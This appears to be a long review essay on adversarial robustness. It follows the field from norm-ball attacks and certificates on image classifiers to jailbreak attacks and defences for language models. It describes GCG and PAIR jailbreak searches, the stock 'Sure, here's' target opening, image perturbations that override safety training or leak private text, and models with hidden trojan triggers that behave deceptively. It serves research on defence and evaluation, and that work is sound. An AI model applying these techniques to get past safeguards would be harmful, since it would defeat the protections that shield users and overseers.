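Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects in a study of 204 ImageNet networks. They used undefended networks to predict a network's accuracy on a new set of photographs from its clean accuracy. A network's effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which it beats that prediction. Its relative robustness is its gain in accuracy on the new photographs over the same network without the defence.

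Suppose a robust network has 70% clean accuracy and scores 62% on the new photographs. Undefended networks with the same clean accuracy usually score 58%, so the robust network's effective robustness is 4 points. If the same design scores 65% without adversarial training, the robust network's relative robustness is −3 points, and a user would be better off without the defence.

Their main test used ImageNetV2, a new test set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet. Among the networks with a defence or extra training data, robustness to norm-ball attacks had practically zero correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to corruptions, the correlation was 0.24. The attacks used small radii, at most 2/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.

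Results were better on video. Taori and colleagues took neighbouring frames that look alike to people and scored each network on the worst frame. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Their average relative robustness was still negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 networks, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy too much to begin with. The benefit still looks real, and one might expect it on video, because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, whereas a new photograph is not a slightly altered copy of an earlier one.

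More surprisingly, adversarial training helped one network by both measures on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. This may be because paintings keep an object's shape while changing its fine texture, and adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns.

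Extra training data was the only method that helped on several kinds of natural shift, and it helped little on ImageNetV2, where in the best case the drop in accuracy shrank from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results to argue for abandoning research on adversarial examples, which they consider a security problem. But the results count against treating robustness in the ball as a general measure of reliability.

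### Drawing the ball around a transformation

The mathematics of the ball has transferred more reliably than the robustness itself. Researchers can limit a rotation by its angle, as mentioned earlier, and Mangal and colleagues cite several methods that extend this to other transformations that a matrix can describe. In general, the attacker picks a list of parameters δ, and a fixed function A applies them to the picture x:

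altered picture = A(x, δ), where the norm of δ is at most ε

If A adds δ to the pixel values, this is the original problem. In Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks, δ may instead control the brightness of individual snowflakes or how far each part of the picture moves. PGD works as before, except that it follows the gradient with respect to δ.

Certificates can also use the parameters. One approach to rotation adapts interval bound propagation:

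1. Divide the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 600 pieces of 0.1 degrees.
2. For each piece, compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take.
3. Pass these ranges through the network. If the label is certain for all 600 pieces, it is certain for the whole range.

Randomized smoothing works too, with random rotations in place of pixel noise. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and at least 99% of the rotated copies get the same label, the formula from Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of about 23 degrees. But rotating a digital picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give exactly the same result as rotating it by 15, because each rotation requires estimating values between pixels. A valid certificate must allow for that error.

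Some transformations are simple enough that none of this is necessary. Whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction produce only 49 pictures, so running the classifier on all of them shows whether any shift changes its label. This would work for the striped picture, where a certificate for pixel changes does not.

These methods are good evidence that research on the ball produced reusable tools. But someone must still list the transformations in advance, and each certificate covers only the family it describes. Separate coverage of several families does not extend to their combinations, as Tramèr and Boneh showed with mixed attacks.

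### Side effects of adversarial training

Adversarial training can also help networks adapt to new tasks, a benefit that has little to do with attacks. Engineers often take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and train it briefly on a smaller dataset for a new task. Hadi Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained networks often do better than ordinary ones after this adaptation, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. If non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training task, as Li, Wang and colleagues argue, a network that relies on them less may well adapt better to a new task.

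Adversarial training has another side effect, which is that it changes the network's gradients. A map of how strongly each pixel affects an ordinary network's answer looks much like static. Tsipras and colleagues found in 2019 that the same maps for an adversarially trained network tend to follow the edges and outlines of the object.

A linear classifier shows why this might happen. Its gradient is simply its list of weights. Suppose pixel value i is on average μᵢ above the midpoint between the classes for cats and μᵢ below it for dogs, and its weight wᵢ is positive. After the worst L-infinity attack, the average score for cats is

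sum of wᵢ × (μᵢ − ε)

Any weight on a pixel with μᵢ smaller than ε now lowers the score, so robust training should remove it. The remaining weights are on pixels where cats and dogs differ clearly, and these are the differences a person is most likely to notice. In the earlier example where every pixel value was 0.01 higher in cats than in dogs, μᵢ is 0.005. At a radius of 1/1,000 all the weights would still be useful, but at 8/255 none would. So a larger ball should give cleaner gradients and lower clean accuracy, at least in this simple model.

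Readable gradients make a network easier to inspect, but they don't show that it recognises objects as people do. The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L-infinity attacks classified only 8.9% of images correctly under small rotations and shifts, which hardly affect human recognition.

Mangal and colleagues list further benefits, including better generalisation and more stable training of image generators. They also cite work on camera-guided systems in which networks tended to be more accurate on the images where they were locally robust. If this holds widely, a failed robustness check could be a sign that an answer is less trustworthy, even without an attacker.

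Other side effects are mixed or harmful. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy varied less between classes in CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy, and that robust networks did not consistently leak more about their training pictures. But most L-infinity networks were badly underconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 21 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, though a simple rescaling removed much of the difference. L-infinity networks were also worse than ordinary ones at recognising pictures from outside their training classes, while L2 networks did about as well as ordinary ones.

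## What happened when these methods met language models?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train chatbots built on these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal. Many researchers who had worked on norm balls moved on to jailbreaks. Robey's doctoral thesis (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, starts with adversarial training on small pictures, including CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Its last two chapters cover SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence that randomly changes the input, and JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for language models. Five of the people who built RobustBench also helped build JailbreakBench.

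### Why a ball does not fit text

PGD can change an image's pixel values in small steps, such as 1/255, but it can't do the same with text because each position holds one token from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Gradients can still suggest which tokens to swap, but only roughly. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used automatic jailbreak search, makes up for this with trial and error. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, count 256,000 model runs for each request at GCG's default settings, while a 20-step PGD attack on an image needs about 20.

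Gradients may not even help attacks on language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an attack on one defended model. The version without gradients succeeded 88% of the time, while the version with gradients succeeded 43% of the time.

Harm is also harder to define than a wrong label. A test picture comes with its correct label, so a classifier's errors are easy to identify. Beyer and colleagues think that deciding whether a reply breaks a developer's rules is probably an ill-defined problem, because language is ambiguous. Even AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. Most researchers use another language model to judge the replies, so the judge's mistakes affect the results.

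Finally, text has no good measure of distance. The obvious candidate is the number of changed tokens, which researchers call the L0 distance. "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" is a harmless question from a test for excessive refusals. Replacing "balloon" with a word for a person changes the right answer, so even a ball of radius one is too big. But a much larger ball is still too small, because a paraphrase can change nearly every token and leave the right answer the same. Chatbot users can also type whatever they like. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for testing language models, concludes that these models have no natural counterpart to the norm limits used for pictures.

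### Moving the ball inside the network

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each later layer produces more lists, called activations. These numbers are continuous, so researchers can define a ball around them and run PGD inside it.

The idea also came from AI alignment research. In the 2018 essay on worst-case guarantees, Christiano suggested letting the adversary control some of a model's internal computation instead of only its inputs. The adversary would need limits, since one with too much control could make any model fail.

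Evan Hubinger explained in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) why a search over inputs might never be enough. Suppose a deceptive model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. An adversary can't produce that input during training, but it might turn up years later. Building on Christiano's work, Hubinger proposed that the adversary should only have to describe a dangerous situation. The training penalty would then depend on the largest value, over all descriptions, of

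P(the situation arises) × P(the model behaves unacceptably in it)

Estimating the second probability requires predicting what the model would do on an input that nobody can show it. Hubinger concluded that the approach depends on understanding the model's internal workings, but did not propose altering activations.

In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), Adam Jermyn proposed training a model to behave well even when an adversary, called the Surgeon, edits its activations to make it behave badly. If the model has an internal switch that turns on bad behavior when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the Surgeon can flip that switch without factoring the number. Jermyn suggested limiting the size of each edit, leaving the last few layers alone, and changing no more than perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. A commenter objected that small edits could not flip a switch that the model stores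 as one very large activation, and suggested limiting the total size of the edits by their L1 or L2 norm, which would again define a norm ball, but around the model's activations instead of its input.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested such a method. Let f be the layers before the edit and g the layers after it. The objective is:

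minimise over θ: the sum over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in the ball of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Casper and colleagues added the perturbation to the activations, giving g(f(x) + δ), rather than to the input as in ordinary adversarial training, g(f(x + δ)). Since nothing else changed, they could reuse PGD. They also tried rescaling the distance to account for activations having different ranges, but this made no clear difference.

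Casper and colleagues use the ball for a different purpose. They hope that a model trained to withstand the activation patterns inside it will also avoid failures that nobody has found. They do not expect real attackers to reach the activations, and some of these patterns may not correspond to any possible input. The argument that robustness in the ball is a minimal requirement no longer applies, because a failure inside this ball may be impossible for any user to trigger.

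The results were good for images and modest for text. Casper and colleagues planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a chosen output, and then trained each model further on clean data.

- On ImageNet, they measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 attacks from the work of Kaufmann and colleagues, none of them used in training. Latent training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did.
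- On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, its advantage was about 1%, both against attacks written by people and in removing trojans.
- In some set-ups with a language model that writes text, both kinds of training made the model more responsive to its trojan.

In the ImageNet test, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for one pass through the data. Most networks given ordinary norm-ball training resisted the 18 attacks less well than before. Kaufmann and colleagues had found the opposite, so the benefit seems to depend on how the training is done.

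In this earlier work, the adversary looked for any perturbation that raised the loss. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues instead had the adversary push the activations toward a particular unwanted behaviour. They found that this could strengthen a wide variety of existing methods.

Later tests cast some doubt on the apparent robustness of models trained against perturbed embeddings or activations. Many jailbreak searches try to make the model start its reply with a stock phrase such as "Sure, here's". Beyer and colleagues asked several models for a harmless blog post and measured the probability each one assigned to that opening. The models trained against perturbations assigned it an extremely low probability even for this harmless request, probably because similar phrases had appeared in their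 training as examples of what to avoid. An attack that aims for the phrase may therefore fail even if the model would still give a harmful answer in other words.

Something similar happened with R2D2, a model trained directly against GCG. It resisted other attacks designed to elicit the same kind of opening to its reply, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The blog-post experiment means that a high score against GCG is weak evidence that latent training works, much as a high score under PGD was weak evidence for image defences that masked their gradients. The experiment does not prove that latent training fails.

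### Certificates for a few changed tokens

Chen and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the robustness of language models, as researchers had done for image classifiers. For the upper bound, they attacked defended models by adding 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, still refused. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases.

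| Defence | Attack designed without the defence | Attack designed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Added reminder to behave safely | 98% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

The filter and the reminder failed against an attack designed for them, as many image defences had. Chen and colleagues don't trust the high robustness figures for the two random defences. Twenty added tokens are enough to change a request's apparent meaning, so they expected the true robustness to be low. They think the randomness only kept their search from finding the failures.

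They therefore computed a lower limit with a version of randomized smoothing. The certificate does not cover the chatbot's reply. It covers a detector, a language model with instructions to say whether a request is harmful. In the version with masking, the procedure is:

1. Make a million copies of the request, and hide each token in each copy with probability β.
2. Run the detector on every copy, and let p be the share that it flags as harmful.
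3. Treat the request as harmful if p is at least some threshold τ.

Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. If a copy happens to hide all d of them, which has probability β^d, the detector sees the same thing as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, it misses every other copy. The share it flags after the attack is therefore at least

p − (1 − β^d)

and the certificate holds if this is still at least τ. (In practice p is a cautious estimate, since it comes from random samples.)

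With β = 0.1, two changed tokens give β^d = 0.01, so the detector must flag more than 99% of the copies of the original request. Three changed tokens raise that to more than 99.9%. If τ were one half, as it typically is for pictures, no certificate would be possible, because changing even one token leaves a guaranteed share of at most 0.1. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, so 46 flagged copies in a million are enough to treat a request as harmful. When they raised τ to 0.1 or 0.5, the average certified radius fell to zero in the cases they checked.

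Such a low threshold could block many harmless requests, because a request gets through only if the detector flags fewer than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using ordinary prompts but did not separately measure its false-alarm rate on new ones.

They also tested random replacement, which swaps each affected token for another token instead of a mask. The table gives the average number of token substitutions, anywhere in the request, that this version could certify with β = 0.1.

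| Model used as the detector | Certified substitutions |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 |
| Estimated limit from human annotation | 2.12 |

The last row comes from the research team's judgement of how many tokens an attacker must change before a request stops being harmful. The average was about three, so a guarantee beyond about two substitutions would not make sense. GPT-4o's certificate is already close to that limit, so for these short requests the main obstacle is the measure of distance, and a better detector would help very little.

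Masking has a separate limit that longer requests do not raise. Even if the detector flags every copy, the formula requires β^d to be at least τ, which allows at most four changed tokens when β is 0.1 and seven when it is 0.25. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, which raised the human limit to 14.6 substitutions, but the average masking certificates for Llama-3-8B were 3.88 and 6.84, just below the two caps. Hiding more tokens raises the cap but leaves less text for the detector to classify.

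In a test closer to the usual attack, Chen and colleagues added padding after each request and smoothed everything except the first ten tokens. With random replacement, they could certify Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 substitutions within the smoothed region. That is far fewer than the 20 tokens their attack adds, and the certificate does not cover added text of arbitrary length.

The mathematics of smoothing carried over well to language models. Chen and colleagues' general method includes Cohen and colleagues' formula for images as a special case, and in principle it could certify a chatbot's replies as well as a detector's decisions. But certifying replies would require a judge that always recognises an unsafe one, and Chen and colleagues expect useful certificates for replies to remain difficult to obtain.

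### Testing without a fixed ball

Beyer and colleagues say fixed perturbation limits such as 8/255 made image results more reliable and easier to compare. Without such a limit, small technical choices can change a language model's measured robustness by more than many defences do.

One experiment ran GCG against Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests. The model's reply is supposed to start with an invisible whitespace token. When the attack code ignored this token, 63% of the attacks succeeded, and when it handled the token correctly, 91% did. The difference is 28 percentage points, or a relative increase of 44%. *AdversariaLLM*, from the same research group, reports success rates "up to 28%" higher after fixing bugs of this kind. It doesn't give the unit, but the figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because it comes from the same attack on a Llama 2 model of the same size.

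Beyer and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose.

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Developer's recommended chat format | 77% |
| Default chat format of a popular software library | 85% |
| Recommended format, weights stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

If a paper tested its defended model with 8-bit weights and the undefended model with the default chat format, it could report a 14-point improvement even if the defence did nothing.

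Even checking whether an attack is legitimate takes more care for text than for images. Jailbreak searches work with tokens, but users type characters, and some token sequences can't result from any typed text. Across 3,000 GCG runs, *AdversariaLLM* rejected 56.4% of candidate attacks for this reason, compared with 54.7% for a common tool. The difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs.

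Other errors come from the judges and from small test sets. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies, and the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. Most test sets contain only 100 to 500 requests. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. With the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a 50% success rate would give an interval from about 49% to 51%.

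Some critics reply that small tests are enough when the effects are large, and that other fields of machine learning have progressed despite flawed measurements. Beyer and colleagues discuss both arguments. Both are fair, but they are strongest for large effects, such as a defence that falls from 100% to zero, and claims of a ten-point improvement need better measurements.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing distance with the amount of computation an attacker needs, measured as the number of arithmetic operations before an attack succeeds on half of the requests. For GCG, the count rose from 20 trillion for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested to 400 trillion for the largest. For an attack that places requests in ready-made templates, it rose only from 8 trillion to 23 trillion.

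This is a useful measure of practical risk, but it isn't a substitute for a fixed ball. The larger Qwen2.5 model has 14 times as many weights, so each step of GCG takes about 14 times as much compute, which accounts for most of the twentyfold increase. The measure also depends on which attacks people know about. A new attack that needs less compute would lower a model's score, whereas a better attack on an image leaves the radius unchanged.

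Different attacks can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The training reduced the PAIR attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but the GCG attack's rose from 36% to 67%. Without an agreed set of permitted inputs, it is unclear which result should count for more.

The old problem of testing defences against weak attacks has also returned. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Milad Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 recent language-model defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers that proposed the defences had reported success rates near zero.

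### Images bring the ball back

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, and the original norm-ball problem applies to them almost unchanged. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute how the reply depends on every pixel, so PGD works much as it does on a classifier. Casper and colleagues list images among the known ways to jailbreak a model.

In 2023, Luke Bailey and colleagues used small perturbations of pictures to attack LLaVA, an open model that combines a language model with the image network CLIP. The attacks had several aims, including overriding the model's safety training and making it reveal private text from the conversation. Each type succeeded more than 80% of the time.

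Adversarial training carries over directly to language models that accept images. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had retrained CLIP on perturbed images, using L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 4/255. Models such as LLaVA could use the retrained CLIP without further training, and it protected them against images that an outsider had subtly altered to mislead their users.

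Only the input side of the problem becomes simple again, though. A chatbot can describe a picture in many acceptable ways, so researchers still need a judge to decide whether a reply is harmful. The ball also leaves out some easy attacks, such as writing harmful instructions across the picture in plain letters. The altered picture is far outside any small ball around the original, and an attacker can make it without computing gradients.

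## Should the simple worst-case problem be solved first?

The third claim for the norm-ball problem is that researchers should solve a simple worst-case problem before attempting harder ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, make the strongest recent case for this in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that researchers have moved from the norm-ball problem to language-model problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They write that if people cannot make progress on carefully scoped formal problems, there is "little hope" for the fuzzier ones.

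The argument for solving the simple problem first could be about difficulty or about measurement. Methods too weak for a small problem may also be too weak for a larger one, but that depends on how the two are related. The argument about measurement is better supported. Designers of image defences published false results even though the goal was exact and an expert could check a defence in two days. Researchers are unlikely to do better on problems where nobody agrees on what counts as success.

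Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying attacks and defences. One is to examine real vulnerabilities, where it is useful to show that a chatbot gives dangerous help even if nobody can define "harm" exactly. The other is to advance scientific understanding, for which they recommend formal sub-problems like the norm ball. They want each paper to state its purpose and reviewers to judge it by that purpose. Under this rule, a norm-ball paper doesn't need to describe a practical threat, such as altered stop signs, but a higher score alone is a poor reason to publish it. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, had made a similar distinction between robustness in general, robustness to worst-case attacks and robustness to practical ones.

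Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, which compares earlier research on robustness with research on language models.

| | Earlier research, mostly on images | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the attacker | easy to work with but incomplete | none |
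| Objective | clear | mixes robustness with alignment |
| Automatic attacks | generally reliable | weak |
| Test data | standard | mix different kinds of harm |
| Access to models | usually full | often only through a company's service |
| Evaluation | standard framework | varies between papers |

Because automatic attacks on language models are weak, researchers also lose a way to check their tests of a defence. With images, they could remove the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. An attack with no limit must succeed, so if the defence still seemed to work, the test was faulty. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even with no limit, while people succeed by hand, so the same check is of little use.

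Schwinn and colleagues also expected few outsiders to re-test language-model defences, because doing so takes so much computing power and effort. That was too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defences the same year. But Schwinn and colleagues' main proposal is only that some researchers study simple, measurable sub-problems while others continue to work on the whole problem.

### Is the field already studying the right problem?

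Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their view. One is that researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real security. On this view, researchers could have invented artificial limits for language models too, but chose to face unrestricted attackers. Rando and colleagues reply that only well-defined problems let people measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results.

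Schwinn and colleagues provide better evidence for the objection than Rando and colleagues do. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or making it polite, got past the safeguards of most leading models of the time. Automatic attacks had missed this, and a researcher who allowed only small changes to a request would probably have missed it too. Open-ended work is clearly needed to discover threats, but it may not be the best way to develop defences against them.

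Schwinn and colleagues also consider the objection that AI is advancing too fast for small problems to be worth solving. Stronger models may become stronger attackers and make today's attack methods obsolete. The agents in *Claudini* showed that this has begun to happen. But an agent that searches for better attacks needs a score to optimize, and simple test problems supply one.

### Is it easier to forbid a behaviour than to classify correctly?

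Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be an easier problem than robust image classification, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input. A classifier's right output depends on the input, since it should answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that a chatbot can convey the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

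Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested the idea in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* with the unambiguous rule that a model must never write the word "purple". They wrote 3,552 questions that would normally elicit the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and fine-tuned three small models to avoid it. They then used GCG, the automatic jailbreak search described earlier, to look for suffixes that would make the models write the word anyway. The table shows how often the models avoided it.

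| Model | Fine-tuned, ordinary questions | Fine-tuned, with suffixes | Adversarially trained, suffixes made for the earlier model | Adversarially trained, suffixes made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 1.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 7.7% |

This pattern of near-perfect scores collapsing under an adaptive attack is familiar from image defences. Llama-2-chat resisted until the search no longer used the usual chat format. So an exact rule did not make the behaviour easy to train into a model.

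A ban on the word "purple" is easy to enforce from outside the model. A short program can block every reply that contains the word, which solves the problem for all possible inputs with no limit on the attacker. No similar filter works for an image classifier, because "dog" is the right answer for some pictures and the filter would have to identify which ones.

A serious objection to solving the norm-ball problem first is that it removes the problem of specification and leaves only enforcement. For chatbots, specification may be the harder part. Kim and colleagues found that filtering outputs by a benchmark's own definition of harm nearly solves existing jailbreak benchmarks, but that those definitions have severe flaws.

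The difficulty is not decisive, though. No short program can recognise bomb-making instructions in every wording, so the filter for a realistic rule is usually another neural network. An attacker can look for harmful replies that this network misses, which makes robust classification a problem again.

### Are layered safeguards and newer models good enough?

Another reply is that companies don't need a robust model if they surround it with enough safeguards. If three filters each miss 5% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. But the misses are no longer independent when an attacker searches for inputs that fool all three filters at once, so the true rate could be much higher. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, which can hide serious weaknesses.

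The last objection they list is that newer models are already harder to attack. They grant that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved and that poor evaluations make progress hard to track.

The best 2026 evidence on both points is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models.

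| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. It also found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. Companies made these gains without first solving the norm-ball problem or anything like it, so "not making any progress" is too strong a description of practical security.

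The results are much weaker evidence about the worst case. A model can pass this test even if a jailbreak succeeds on half the requests in a field. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Other assessments are also mixed. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than earlier OpenAI models, but that many of the problems FAR.AI's testers find still have no technical solution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that attempts to break models before release regularly miss failures. These findings support Rando and colleagues' distinction between average and worst-case security more than they support the claim in their title.

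### Carlini's advice: choose a different problem

Carlini's paper with Rando recommends returning to small formal problems, but in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he drew nearly the opposite practical lesson from the same record. He told them to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, because they would lose. Any solution to such a problem would also solve the adversarial-example problem, which remains unsolved after thousands of papers.

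Some current projects clearly include the simple worst-case problem as a special case. Developers of "un-finetunable" models want to publish a model's weights without letting anyone retrain it for harmful purposes. Rando and colleagues point out that the attacker here can change the weights as well as the input, and that the space of weights often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of inputs.

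Text jailbreaks are a less clear case. When asked, Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than images, since a prompt has far fewer dimensions than a picture. That advantage is uncertain, because Carlini's rough figures of 1,000 words per prompt and 100,000 choices per word give 10^5,000 possible prompts, more than the about 10^3,780 pictures in the usual ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph.

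Alignment researchers may find the advice hard to follow. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, considers proposals that use a second, "helper" model to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper predicts which replies people will like, and training can exploit its errors, much like the search for highly rated plans in Christiano's example. The essay rates the risk of such exploitation as high for this method and for debate between AI systems, and low to medium for imitation learning. These ratings are subjective, but no approach on the list avoids the risk entirely.

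In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini said he expected models to stay roughly as vulnerable as they were, and suggested working around the problem by building systems that remain safe when the model makes a mistake. For example, an AI agent that uses websites could run inside a program that never lets it type into a password box. Nothing an attacker writes to the model can change that rule. However, the rule makes the agent less useful and misses any password box built in an unusual way.

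This is good advice for people who have to deploy something soon, but it works only for harms that someone can state as an exact rule, as with "purple", and it leaves the original problem unsolved. The essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024) takes the opposite approach, and its full title describes the original problem as "a baby version of general AI alignment".

### When does an easy problem help with a hard one?

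The case for solving the simple problem first combines two arguments. One is that failure on the simple problem predicts failure on the hard one, which is true only if any solution to the hard problem would also solve the simple one. The other is that solving the simple problem would help with the hard one, which is true only if both share the obstacle that makes the hard one hard.

The norm ball does not fully meet the condition about failure, because in some respects it is harder than many real problems. Its attacker may be too powerful, as Carlini suspected. Its defender has to label every picture correctly and cannot refuse, ask a person or ban the attacker.

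These options can matter a lot. Suppose each attempt to misuse a system succeeds 1% of the time, and each failed attempt leads to a ban 10% of the time. An attacker then succeeds before being banned only about 9% of the time, and needs about 11 accounts on average to succeed once. In the norm-ball problem, the attacker can keep trying indefinitely without risk. A company could therefore fail to solve the norm-ball problem and still run a reasonably safe service, at least where one successful attack does limited harm.

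In machine unlearning, the simple problem and the harder one have different obstacles. The original task was to remove one training example's influence, so that the model became indistinguishable from one never trained on it. Rando and colleagues note that this task has exact solutions. Researchers now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge of bioweapons, while keeping the rest of biology. The exact solutions help little with this, because the knowledge is spread over many examples and nobody can say precisely where it ends.

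Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, makes a similar point about the board game Go in The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and researchers may be close to making Go programs very hard to attack. Gleave says this is "not much consolation" for securing general-purpose systems.

Skipping the simple problem has not worked well either. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) put no limit on the attacker. Their system, built at Redwood Research, had to continue a story without injuring any character. A model wrote sentences, and a classifier blocked those that seemed to describe an injury. Contractors looked for descriptions of injuries that the classifier would allow, sometimes with a tool that suggested word changes, and the team retrained the classifier on what they found.

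Adversarial training raised the average time needed to find a failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but did not eliminate failures. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training.

In the retrospective *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler concedes that the project fell well short of its goal. Ziegler also notes that the classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand that a scene involved an injury, whereas the team was mainly worried about capable systems that do harm because their aims are wrong. A larger model might have scored better without anyone learning much about alignment.

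The team then switched to tasks where a program could recognise every failure, but it still put no limit on the attacker. It abandoned these tasks after several months of slow progress. Even researchers who deliberately started with a hard problem ended up wanting an exact definition of failure.

Cryptography suggests that exactness may matter more than simplicity. Carlini said in the interview that AES, a standard encryption method, has no general proof of security. People developed it through decades of attacks and repairs, but they had an exact goal: with a 128-bit key, an attacker should need about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would worry about an attack that took 2^127 steps and call it a break, even though no computer could carry it out. Because the target was exact, they could notice even a twofold weakness long before it was dangerous. Carlini noted that their job was easier in one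 way, because a cipher only has to resist attack, while a model also has to be useful.

### Bounded test problems for language models

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the robustness of a model f in much the same way as robustness in a ball:

robustness of f = 1 − [ the largest risk(a, f) over all admissible attacks a ]

The formula is easy to write down, but someone has to decide which attacks are admissible and what counts as a risk. Researchers have suggested several ways to simplify those choices.

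- **Slurs only.** Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general.
- **A target reply.** They also suggest scoring attacks by how much they raise the probability of a chosen reply, which removes the need for a judge.
- **A hidden key.** In another of their proposals, a model reveals a key only if the prompt contains a secret trigger.
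- **Limited changes.** Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length or make a bounded change to a sentence.

The target reply has a known weakness, since a model can learn to avoid a stock opening without becoming safe.

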